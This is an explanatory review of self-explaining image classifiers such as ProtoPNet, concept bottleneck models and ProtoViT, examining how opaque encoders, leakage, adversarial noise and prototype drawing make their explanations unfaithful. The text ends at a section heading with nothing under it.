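# Unreadable components in classifiers that explain themselves: when explanations stop being faithful, and what follows for trust

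## How a classifier that explains itself works

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a bird species for a photograph or a grade of arthritis for a knee X-ray. The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of coefficients, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on example images. Nobody can look at the weights and see why the network classified one photograph as a sparrow and another as a wren. This hardly matters in a birdwatcher's phone app, but it matters to a radiologist who has to decide whether to act on the output.

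Two lines of research try to explain why a classifier chose a class. Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it. Self-explaining classifiers are networks built so that the explanation is one of the steps that produce the class. Some compare parts of the image with stored examples, or prototypes ("this looks like the head of that sparrow"). Others first score named concepts ("black wings", "hooked beak") and derive the class from the scores. Both kinds still begin with an ordinary deep network that nobody can read, and later steps can add other unreadable components. Researchers disagree about how faithful the explanations are despite these components, and about how much to trust them.

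### Explaining a finished network, or building the explanation in

A post-hoc explanation of an image classifier is often a saliency map, a heat map marking the pixels that most affect the output. It can also be a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) made an influential case against relying on either in fields such as medicine, bail and parole.

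If a surrogate agreed with the black box on every possible input, it would be the same function in readable form, and the black box would be unnecessary. So if people still need the black box, the surrogate must be wrong on some inputs. With 90% agreement, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user usually cannot tell which. Even where the outputs agree, the surrogate can give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. A defendant would then read that the model predicts his rearrest because he is black, even though the model does not use race.

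Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which region of an image the network uses, but not what the network does with it. In one of Rudin's illustrations, a photograph of a husky has almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin disputes the common view that readable models are less accurate, calling this trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. Her main example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. It predicts rearrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs. She also gives a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. Finite data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large, varied set probably includes a readable model. The argument depends heavily on that last step, and she offers the idea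 as a hypothesis.

This argument is most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, like age or number of arrests. A pixel means nothing by itself, so for images some part of the model has to construct the features. Rudin accepts this, and for computer vision she makes the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability can be built into a model without losing accuracy. Her example is a prototype network she developed with colleagues, and she writes that its explanations are "the actual computations of the model".

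### ProtoPNet, step by step

The network is ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *This Looks Like That*. (Both papers circulated in 2018 and came out in final form in 2019, the date that most of the literature gives.) In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) write the whole family of such networks as h(g(f(x))), where x is the image, f is the encoder, g compares the encoder's output with the prototypes, and h turns the comparisons into a class. ProtoPNet's layout is still the template, and *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes the same three parts in the same order.

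For a bird photograph the calculation runs as follows.

1. The encoder, a standard convolutional network with two small extra layers, turns the image into an H × W grid of vectors, each with D numbers. In the bird model a picture of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 7 × 7 grid, with D set to 128, 256 or 512. Each of the 49 vectors stands, roughly, for one area of the picture. The space in which these vectors lie is the latent space.
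2. The model holds a stock of prototypes, each of them a vector of the same length D. For every prototype p and every grid vector z it computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.
3. For each prototype the model keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and drops the rest. One number now stands for how strongly that prototype's pattern appears somewhere in the picture.
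4. The final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the products, separately for each class. There is no constant term. The class with the highest total wins, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the totals into probabilities.

The similarity score falls steeply with distance, from a maximum of log(1/ε) at zero distance to about 0.7 at d² = 1. It then approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a prototype can count against a class only through a negative weight in step 4.

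Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, 2,000 in all. They tested the classifier on cropped photographs with six different encoders, and its accuracy ranged from 76% to 80%. Compared with using the same encoders without prototypes, accuracy was modestly lower for four of the six, by at most 3.5 points, and the largest gain was 2.9 points.

### Training, and the sign of the weights

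In the first of three training stages, the final layer stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong classes. A cluster term pulls at least one grid vector of each training image towards some prototype of the image's own class, and a separation term pushes the image's grid vectors away from the prototypes of other classes. The only human input is each image's class label. Because training includes no information about which patches look alike to people, patches that are close in latent space may not look similar.

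Stage two is projection. Until this point a prototype is a free-floating vector with no picture behind it. Projection replaces it with the nearest grid vector from any training image of the same class:

p ← the z that minimises ‖z − p‖, over all grid vectors z of that class's training images.

After projection, each prototype is exactly the encoder's output for one area of one real photograph, and the model can show the user that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, that lead must be more than 13.8 points, so the theorem doesn't cover close cases, though their predictions may also stay unchanged.

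In stage three, an optimiser refits only the final layer's weights. It penalises the absolute size of every weight that links a prototype to a class other than the prototype's own.

Later accounts disagree about the sign of these weights, which affects how to read a score. In the original paper, a prototype starts with a weight of +1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) also reports. In stage one, the negative weights penalize the encoder for placing a patch of one species near a prototype of another. The stage-three penalty then pushes these weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues did not want the model to rely on reasoning by elimination ("it is not species K, so it is species L"). *Deformable ProtoPNet*, a 2021 successor, keeps the same penalty.

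Training pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, but some can stay negative. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, state that ProtoPNet constrains its final weights to be positive, but the original does not. Baniecki and Biecek explain that a later prototype network, PIP-Net, does forbid negative weights, which may be the source of the confusion. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) describes own-class weights as positive and all others as negative, which is true only of the starting values. The difference matters because, with 200 classes and 2,000 prototypes, 398,000 of the final layer's 400,000 weights link a prototype to a class other than its own, so even small leftover weights can add up.

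### A worked example

Suppose a very small ProtoPNet has to tell two species apart, A and B. For A it holds a head prototype and a branch prototype, the branch being what the bird happened to sit on in the training photograph. For B it holds a wing and a tail. A new photograph comes in, and steps 1 to 4 give these numbers:

| Prototype | Class | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
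| Head | A | 0.019 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Branch | A | 0.052 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wing | B | 0.157 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tail | B | 0.287 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The distances assume natural logarithms and a negligible ε. Class A scores 4.0 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 5.5 and class B scores 2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The softmax converts A's 2.0-point lead into a probability of 88%. The user sees essentially this table with pictures added. For each prototype, it shows the training patch, the matching region of the new photograph, the similarity and the points.

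Scores of this size are realistic. Chen and colleagues show a woodpecker whose head scores 6.5 and whose wing scores 4.4 against prototypes of its own species. A prototype that matches a branch is also realistic, because they found that some prototypes match the background. They proposed a pruning step to remove these.

The example sets the weights between a prototype and the other class to zero, which is what stage three aims for. If they had stayed at −0.5, A would score 5.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 3.75 and B would score 3.5 − 0.5 × 7.0 = 0. A's lead would nearly double for the same picture, and a user who saw only the patches in A's favour would not see why.

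### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the same structure as ProtoPNet but uses named concepts instead of prototypes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea of predicting a set of human-chosen concepts from the image, then predicting the class from those predictions alone. Here f is again the encoder, g produces one score per concept, and h maps the scores to a class. For birds, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a linear layer for h. For knee X-rays, they used ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and a small three-layer network for h, which is harder to interpret than a weighted sum.

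Because its concepts are named, this model needs the concept values for each training picture as well as the class, whereas ProtoPNet needs only the class. The named concepts also let a user intervene. If a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image, she can correct the concept value, and h computes the prediction again. Koh and colleagues point out that this makes sense only to the extent that the model's version of "bone spur" matches the real one.

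A concept bottleneck model can be trained in three ways. An independent bottleneck trains h, the part that predicts the class from the concepts, on the true concept values. A sequential bottleneck trains the concept predictor first and then trains h on its outputs. A joint bottleneck trains both at once and minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the weight of the concept error. In the sequential and joint versions, h receives a real-valued score for each concept, such as 2.3 or −0.7, before any rounding to yes or no. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines h as taking concepts that are strictly 0 or 1, though many of these models don't restrict them this way.

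On the bird data, the joint model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training, the only one of the three schemes in which the class error can change the concept scores, therefore recovered most of the accuracy the other two lost. Its concept error was no worse, at about 3%, so checking concept accuracy alone would not reveal any change.

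### Faithful, or merely convincing

An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to images. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful. In the worked example, a card that showed only the matching heads would be plausible, but it would leave out the branch, which supplied 1.5 of A's 5.5 points.

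Jacovi and Goldberg consider a convincing but wrong explanation the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a rearrest prediction with a persuasive explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They also warn against using human success as evidence of faithfulness. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, but none of the highlights would reflect how the system reached its answer.

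Self-explaining classifiers are supposed to avoid this problem by design. Elhadri and colleagues list the usual reasons for believing this of ProtoPNet: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Nauta and Seifert (2023) make the strongest claim, in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*. They say that the correctness of the reasoning process "is fulfilled by design", and that the only part of the explanation without this guarantee is the picture that stands for each prototype. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a similar argument for concept bottlenecks, which is that all information from the image passes through the concepts, so the concepts should explain the prediction well.

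This is partly right, because anyone with the table above can recompute 5.5 and 3.5 exactly, since nothing else enters the sums. A surrogate that is wrong one time in ten doesn't allow that. But the table starts at the similarities. It shows that the head scored 4.0, not how the encoder produced that score. Nauta and Seifert concede this under a different heading. They call the explanation "correct" but say it deliberately leaves out the encoder's calculations.

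The main question is whether an explanation with that gap can be called faithful. Rudin's dilemma gives a fairly strict standard, on which a completely faithful explanation is the model itself. Her three rules for predicting rearrest meet this standard because they are the whole model. ProtoPNet's table falls short because it contains all of h and records the output of g but omits f. A defender can answer that people explaining how they recognised a sparrow don't describe the workings of their visual cortex either, and that "this head looks like that head" is the right level of explanation. That answer works only if the network's measure of similarity is close to what the reader understands by "looks like", and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found cases where it is not. Baniecki and Biecek go further and regard the interpretability of prototype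 networks as superficial.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a model's design does not settle whether its explanations are faithful. They call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted", and hold that a self-explaining model should face the same tests as a post-hoc method. They also think that one counterexample proves little, because every explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input. It is more useful to measure how faithful the explanations are for particular models and inputs.

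### Where an unreadable component can sit

In the calculation from image to class there are six places where the explanation can part company with the computation:

- The encoder. Schlinge and colleagues describe it as a black-box network, often one that somebody else trained for another purpose. The user learns that two heads match and cannot tell whether colour, shape or texture made them match, an ambiguity that Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, set out to reduce.
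- The picture of the match. The model compares vectors, and a separate procedure decides which pixels to show for them. It can mark the head when the vector also depends on the surroundings.
- The prototype. Its patch may have no meaning that a person recognises, or may show something irrelevant to the species, like the branch.
- The final layer. Four weights are easy to read. Among 400,000, some of them possibly negative, a display of the top few matches can omit a good deal of the sum.
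- The concept score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes each concept as having its own latent representation, from which the model predicts whether the concept is present. A real number has room for more than a yes or no, and the surplus, known as leakage, can carry information about the class under the concept's name.
- A side channel. Some models let h see the image, or features of it, as well as the concepts, and part of the prediction then bypasses everything that has a name.

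## The encoder: what the network counts as similar

A ProtoPNet explanation shows two patches side by side with a similarity score. The score is computed from the distance between two vectors, but the reader judges similarity by looking at the pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanation works only if the score and the reader's judgement agree, meaning that two patches are close in latent space if and only if they look alike to a person.

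They derive it from the purpose of interpretability, which is to describe the model's internal reasoning accurately and in terms a person can understand. When one birdwatcher tells another "this head looks like that one", the second learns something only if both compare heads in the same way. If the network compares heads by some other standard, the reader would have to examine the latent vectors to find out what it is, and those vectors come from the encoder, which nobody can read.

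The equivalence is necessary for the explanation to work, but the derivation also requires the reader and the network to treat the patches as similar for the same reasons. If a network matches heads by colour and a reader matches them by shape, the two could agree on every photograph in a test set and then disagree about a bird with unusual plumage.

Distance in latent space can differ from how similar two patches look to a reader. When patches that look different are close together, the explanation shows a resemblance that isn't there. The network may also place patches that look alike far apart, in which case it is responding to something the reader can't see.

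### Why latent distance drifts away from appearance

ProtoPNet learns what counts as similar from class labels alone. *PIP Net* (2023) calls the mismatch between latent similarity and visible similarity a "semantic gap", and hypothesizes that it arises mainly because earlier prototype networks regulate interpretability only at the class level. Such a network can use any feature that is common in one species' photographs and rare in the others', such as a wing bar, a type of branch, or a trace left by the camera. Neural networks also tend to rely on texture and colour where people rely on shape, so even a match on the right body part may depend on a different property from the one the reader notices.

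The encoder's sensitivity to small changes is another cause. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, explain that an unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into an arbitrarily large change in latent space. The standard way to express this is the Lipschitz constant L. An encoder f has constant L around an image x if, for every other image y,

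distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × distance between x and y.

Ordinary training does not limit L. A small move in latent space can also be enough to change an explanation, because ProtoPNet's similarity score is steepest close to the prototype. In the worked example above, the head prototype scored 4.0 at a squared distance of 0.019, or a distance of about 0.14. If the grid vector moved another 0.26 directly away from the prototype, the score would drop to 2.0 and the head would lose half its points.

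### Close in latent space, different to the eye

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this direction on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They trained three ProtoPNets, each with a different encoder (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19). Then they took a photograph that a network classified correctly and chose one of its strongest prototypes, such as a head that the network had matched to the bird's head. They used an optimisation procedure to search for faint noise that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere clearly wrong, such as the stomach. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice.

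It worked with all three encoders. In one published example, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. The similarity scores were very high, and the networks still assigned the noisy pictures to the right species.

The predicted species can still be correct because ProtoPNet's score ignores where in the picture a match lies. A prototype of a head adds the same points to the score if it matches the stomach instead of the head. A user could notice this error only in the picture of the match, not in the table of scores.

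To measure how often this is possible, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified test photographs of birds and tried to move each of the five strongest prototypes to an arbitrary other place. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This is a lenient criterion for success, but almost every photograph still had a near-identical version with a nonsensical explanation.

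A defender can object that ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to fool a particular network. Hoffmann and colleagues accept part of this and call the result "not overly surprising", since researchers already knew that such noise can change a network's classifications. The success rate measures how many photographs can be given a bad explanation by adding this noise, not how many get one without it.

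Baniecki and Biecek report a failure in PIP-Net that occurs without noise. PIP-Net's final layer has only positive weights, so if no prototype appears in an image, no class should collect any points, and the model can abstain instead of guessing. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal, then gave them photographs of birds. The models never abstained. On average, they also accepted about 65% of the birds as the same kind of image as their training data, even under more favourable thresholds than the one PIP-Net's designers proposed.

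Presumably the models matched a pattern stored from skin or bone to a picture of a bird, which would be a very clear case of latent similarity without visible similarity. But this is one team's result in its own set-up, and Baniecki and Biecek present it as a failure to reproduce what PIP-Net's designers reported. The models' failure to flag the bird is still a practical worry for hospitals, because a model that can flag unfamiliar images is supposed to catch the wrong scan or a badly taken image.

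### Alike to the eye, far apart in latent space

For the other direction, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail. They randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species and compressed all the training photographs of those species at 20% quality. People can hardly see the difference. Something similar could happen by accident when a team collects training images from several sources.

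They trained networks with the same three encoders on this mixed set. At test time they took a compressed photograph from one of the affected species, noted the prototype it matched most strongly, and then gave the network the original, uncompressed version. The similarity to that prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look the same to a person. The ranking of the prototypes also changed in the cases they plotted, and those that scored highest for one version were generally not those that scored highest for the other.

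The three networks' accuracy also fell, from between 80% and 82% on a test set compressed in the same way as the training set to 44.8%, 46.1% and 49.6% on the original test set. These averages understate the drop for the affected species, because half of the test photographs are identical in both sets. If the two halves were about equally hard to begin with, accuracy on the affected species fell from around 80% to between 9% and 18%.

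So the networks had come to depend heavily on the compression. An ordinary classifier would probably do the same as ProtoPNet here, because Hoffmann and colleagues had planted a perfect clue that halves the number of candidate species. The concern here is that the explanations didn't show this dependence. With compressed photographs, the networks matched bird parts to similar-looking bird parts, and every comparison seemed sensible.

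This case also shows that the reader's and the network's similarity judgments can match for different reasons. In the compressed test photographs, the patches look alike to the reader and the network treats them as similar, so the equivalence seems to hold. The difference in reasons appears only with the uncompressed version, so a user who never sees both versions has no way of discovering it.

Hoffmann and colleagues think the problem is worse in medicine. Most people can spot a silly explanation of a bird photograph, but with a scan the user may be hoping to learn from the network what the disease looks like. They suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound, and differences in lighting, device or zoom, would cause similar trouble, though they tested none of these.

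### What it costs to narrow the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues also tried to repair both failures. They used adversarial training to counter the noise, adding deliberately perturbed images to the training data. This reduced the success rate of the prototype-moving procedure from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. A loss of about 20 points is hard to accept when the repair still fails on roughly three photographs in ten.

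Hoffmann and colleagues tried to counter the compression effect by giving every training image, whatever its species, a 50% chance of being compressed. This made the similarity scores much less erratic but did not eliminate the effect. They describe both of their countermeasures as reducing accuracy, but in their own results this one reduced it by less than two points. The networks scored 76.3%, 77.7% and 76.3% on uncompressed photographs, compared with 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% for ordinary ProtoPNets. The main limitation is that somebody has to suspect compression first, and random compression does nothing about a clue that nobody has thought of, such as a ruler that appears mostly beside malignant moles.

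Later work suggests that adversarial training doesn't always reduce performance so much. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) applied it to AudioProtoPNet, a prototype network for bird calls. The classifier got better at handling recordings that differ from the training data, and its prototype explanations became more stable under attacks designed to make a recording's latent vectors resemble a randomly chosen prototype. The data and the measure of success are different, so this result does not overturn the 20-point loss on photographs.

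Khan and colleagues target the encoder's sensitivity directly. During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the encoder whenever the latent vector moves by more than L times the change in the image. They also prove that if a classification is safe as long as the latent vector moves by no more than ε, and the encoder stretches distances by at most L, then the classification is safe against any change to the image of size ε/L or less. With ε = 1 and L = 10, for example, it is safe against changes of up to 0.1.

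The drawback of a smaller L is that it also squeezes the latent space, so the prototypes move closer together and ε shrinks. A strong penalty can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Because the method checks only random samples of noise, Khan and colleagues describe the resulting robustness as empirical and not certified. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of every model without the penalty to almost zero. These networks are small and have one whole-image prototype per class, which makes them much simpler than a classifier with 2,000 bird-part prototypes.

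A bound on L keeps nearly identical patches close together in latent space. It also makes the noise attack harder, because faint noise can no longer move a stomach's vector very far. But no bound on L can ensure that patches which are close in latent space look alike. Khan and colleagues mention that the most stable encoder sends every image to the same point, so even patches that look nothing alike end up together. Something else in training has to keep unlike patches apart. In this method that is the classification loss, which only needs to separate the classes.

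Other designers try to bring the encoder's measure of similarity closer to a person's. PIP-Net trains its encoder to give matching results for two altered versions of the same image, so that changes a person would ignore have less effect. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture so that the user can see whether the match depended on colour. One can also change a single property of a picture, such as its colour, and check whether the prototype still responds. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this test is faithful to the model, whereas a caption from a separate vision-language model only describes what that model detects in the patch. Human ratings confirm that the network's measure of similarity differs from people's judgements, and Elhadri and colleagues still count this gap as unresolved in their survey of work up to 2025.

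### Birds classified by parts of cars

Baniecki and Biecek tested whether the classifier needs meaningful prototypes by giving a bird classifier prototypes made from cars.

They used ProtoViT, a successor of ProtoPNet whose encoder is a vision transformer. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four small patches, and the similarity score is the sum of their cosine similarities, so the maximum score is 4. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. The models had about 2,000 prototypes for the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, and their training included a projection step like ProtoPNet's.

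Baniecki and Biecek used photographs of cars in two ways. In one version, they trained ProtoViT as usual but projected the prototypes onto car photographs. In the other, they fully trained the model on birds, replaced each prototype with the most similar car patches, and re-tuned the final layer. They also repeated the procedure with birds from 13 species not among the 200. The table gives the accuracy on the original bird test set, averaged over five runs.

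| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Cars, projected in training | Cars, swapped in afterwards | Unseen bird species, swapped in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 74.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 77.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 68.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |

With the CaiT encoder, the classifier lost 1.5 points of accuracy when all its prototypes were replaced with pieces of cars. The resulting 85.7% is almost the same as the 85.8% that the ProtoViT paper reported for the ordinary version. Perhaps more surprisingly, prototypes showing birds of other species (last column) did no better than cars with CaiT and just 0.6 points better with DeiT-Small. Only the smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, did noticeably better with birds.

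The explanations are strange. The model recognises a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Blue parts of a lazuli bunting match blue parts of a car. One prototype links black wings with black car doors, and another links the orange areas of birds with those of cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn against seeing sense in these pairs, which readers quickly start to do. The idea that the model matches by colour is itself a guess based on a few pictures. Readers make the same kind of guess when the prototypes are birds, with less reason to doubt it.

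### Prototypes as coordinates

Baniecki and Biecek take the result as evidence that the network relies on opaque latent vectors, but they leave it to future research to explain why headlights can help to identify birds. One plausible inference, which they did not test, is that the prototypes work as coordinates. A ship can fix its position from its distances to three lighthouses, whatever the lighthouses look like. Similarly, an image's similarity scores for 2,000 prototypes may pin down where it lies in latent space, regardless of what the prototypes depict.

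A little algebra shows why this could work. Take a single latent vector z and prototypes p₁, p₂, and so on, all scaled to length 1, so that the cosine similarity between z and a prototype is simply the product pᵢ·z. With aᵢ as the final layer's weights, the score for a class is:

a₁(p₁·z) + a₂(p₂·z) + … = (a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …)·z = w·z.

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier on the latent vector, with weights w. If the prototypes point in enough different directions to span the latent space, we can produce any w by choosing the aᵢ. This is true whether the prototypes are bird patches, car patches or random vectors. ProtoPNet's bird model has 2,000 prototypes in a space of at most 512 dimensions, which is more than the number needed to span it.

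The algebra is exact only for one vector. A real prototype network scans the whole picture and keeps the best match for each prototype, ProtoViT combines up to four patches, and training discourages large weights on other classes. These complications may give a prototype's content more influence than the formula suggests.

Related experiments make the idea credible, though. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replaced each latent vector with a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. In one test they took two separately trained collections of word vectors with unrelated coordinates, and described about 20,000 words by their similarity to 300 randomly drawn anchor words. A word's nearest neighbour in the other collection was then usually the same word, whereas matching with the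 raw vectors failed completely. So similarities to arbitrary reference points can preserve most of what a vector contains. Moschella and colleagues add that the anchors may even come from outside the training data.

They also advise drawing anchors from every class when the task is classification, so the choice of anchors matters somewhat. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) explains that anchors that are redundant or cover the space poorly directly limit the quality of the description.

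That caveat may help explain the weakest column in the table, where projecting onto cars during training lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. For this test, Baniecki and Biecek assigned the 8,144 car photographs to the 200 species at random, and each prototype could use only the cars assigned to its own species, about 40 on average. The later swap could search all 8,144 for the closest match. If the coordinates reading fully explained the results, a random handful of cars per species should have done nearly as well as the full set, unless patches from those few cars covered the relevant part of latent space badly.

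### What the swap proves

Baniecki and Biecek deliberately replaced the prototypes, with full access to the model, and then re-tuned it to recover the lost accuracy. A bird classifier would not end up with headlights as prototypes by accident, because in normal training the projection step draws each prototype from photographs of the right species. Plain projection onto cars also scored much lower, which suggests that what a prototype shows makes some difference.

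A defender could also point out that the swap picked the car patch closest to each original prototype, so an orange bumper may serve the same function as an orange breast did. In that case the vectors still do roughly what they did before, and only the pictures are wrong. I think this is quite a good defence of the network but a poor one of the explanation, since users see only the pictures. Testing it would require replacing the prototypes with random vectors and re-tuning, an experiment that Baniecki and Biecek do not report.

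These objections narrow the claim, but accuracy is still no evidence that prototypes carry meaning. A model that scores 85.7% on the standard bird test could be comparing birds with birds or with cars. The usual claim is that prototype networks explain themselves and are about as accurate as a black box, but their accuracy doesn't show that they explain themselves.

Explanations can also get worse without any loss of accuracy when nobody has tampered with the classifier. *OPAL* (2026) proposes another prototype classifier and tests it without the two mechanisms that keep its prototypes distinct and tied to one region of the image. Accuracy stayed the same, but the prototypes matched the same body part much less consistently and became less stable under small changes to the image.

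Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, found that accuracy and explanation quality can conflict. Their network explains a classification by retrieving whole training images, and they score how closely these resemble the input with two standard formulas for perceived similarity. When they relaxed the training term that limits each explanation to a few relevant prototypes, or enlarged the latent space, accuracy rose and explanation quality fell moderately. The formulas approximate human judgement, so they may also miss similarities or differences that people would see, but unlike accuracy, they measure resemblance between images.

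Baniecki and Biecek also show that someone can deliberately alter a prototype network so that its displayed explanation conceals what changed the prediction. They consider concept bottleneck models harder to manipulate because each concept has a name and labelled examples to check it against, while a prototype has only its picture.

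## Locating a prototype in the image

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph using only vectors. To show the user what matched, it then maps each vector back to a patch of pixels, but this step doesn't affect the classification. The sums in the table of scores can therefore be exact even if the boxes on the photographs are in the wrong place.

### From a grid cell to a rectangle

Each prototype has a similarity map, the 7 × 7 grid of similarities from which the network takes the highest value. The drawing procedure for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three steps.

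1. It enlarges the map to 224 × 224 by smooth interpolation, so that each cell becomes a blurred square of 32 × 32 pixels.
2. It keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values.
3. It draws the smallest rectangle that contains all of them.

Suppose a head prototype matches best in the second row and fifth column. That cell covers pixel rows 33 to 64 and pixel columns 129 to 160. Five per cent of the picture is about 2,500 pixels, or two and a half cells, so a map with a single peak gives a box roughly 50 pixels wide around the cell. But if a cell in the sixth row and first column has almost the same similarity, some of its pixels may also be in the top 5%. The box would then have to include both cells and would cover about half the picture, although only the best cell counted towards the score.

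ProtoTree, a variant that replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, avoids this problem by setting every cell except the best one to zero before the enlargement. Schlinge and colleagues report that ProtoPool and PIP-Net use the same enlargement as ProtoPNet.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that the ProtoPNet paper gives no justification for this procedure. They also object that a smooth heat map looks like a measurement for every pixel, when the network computed only 49 numbers. Their main objection is that the procedure ignores the encoder and assumes that the top-right cell describes the top right of the picture. Swapping the rows and columns of the grid inside the network would move a box from the top right to the bottom left, yet every score would stay the same, because ProtoPNet takes the highest similarity wherever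 it occurs.

Ordinary convolutional encoders keep the cells in order, so in practice the bigger problem is how much of the picture each cell depends on.

### How much of the picture one cell can depend on

The receptive field of a cell is the set of all pixels that can affect its vector. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of the layer below, whose outputs come from windows of their own, so the field grows from layer to layer. If the field is r pixels wide and neighbouring outputs are j pixels apart, another layer with a window of width k increases the field's width to

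r + (k − 1) × j.

The encoder also shrinks the grid several times, doubling j each time, so late layers widen the field much more than early ones. In ResNet-50, a common encoder, the first two layers produce a field 11 pixels wide. Sixteen layers with 3 × 3 windows follow. Four of them add 8 pixels each, four add 16, six add 32 and two add 64. The final field is 427 pixels wide, the figure that Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) give in *This actually looks like that*.

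The receptive field is nearly twice as wide as a 224-pixel picture. It reaches 213 pixels to each side of its centre, so a cell in the middle of the grid can depend on every pixel, and even a corner cell can depend on more than 90% of them. In the example, the square for the head covers 2% of the picture, but the vector for that square may depend on almost all of the rest. Carmichael and colleagues found that most encoders in earlier prototype networks have an average receptive field of 100% of the image. The smallest average, for VGG19, was about 70%.

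Elhadri and colleagues list inaccurate pictures of prototypes among the obstacles to interpretability, but papers still read the box in the usual way. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) states that the grid position of the best match "precisely localizes the semantic part in the input", and *OPAL* calls the corresponding patch the "exact evidence" for the score. These claims hold for the grid cell, but for the patch only if the receptive field is about as small as the patch.

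However, a receptive field contains every pixel that can affect the vector, including many that may hardly matter. If the distant pixels have little influence, the box could still be a fair summary. Researchers have tested this by deleting or changing pixels.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

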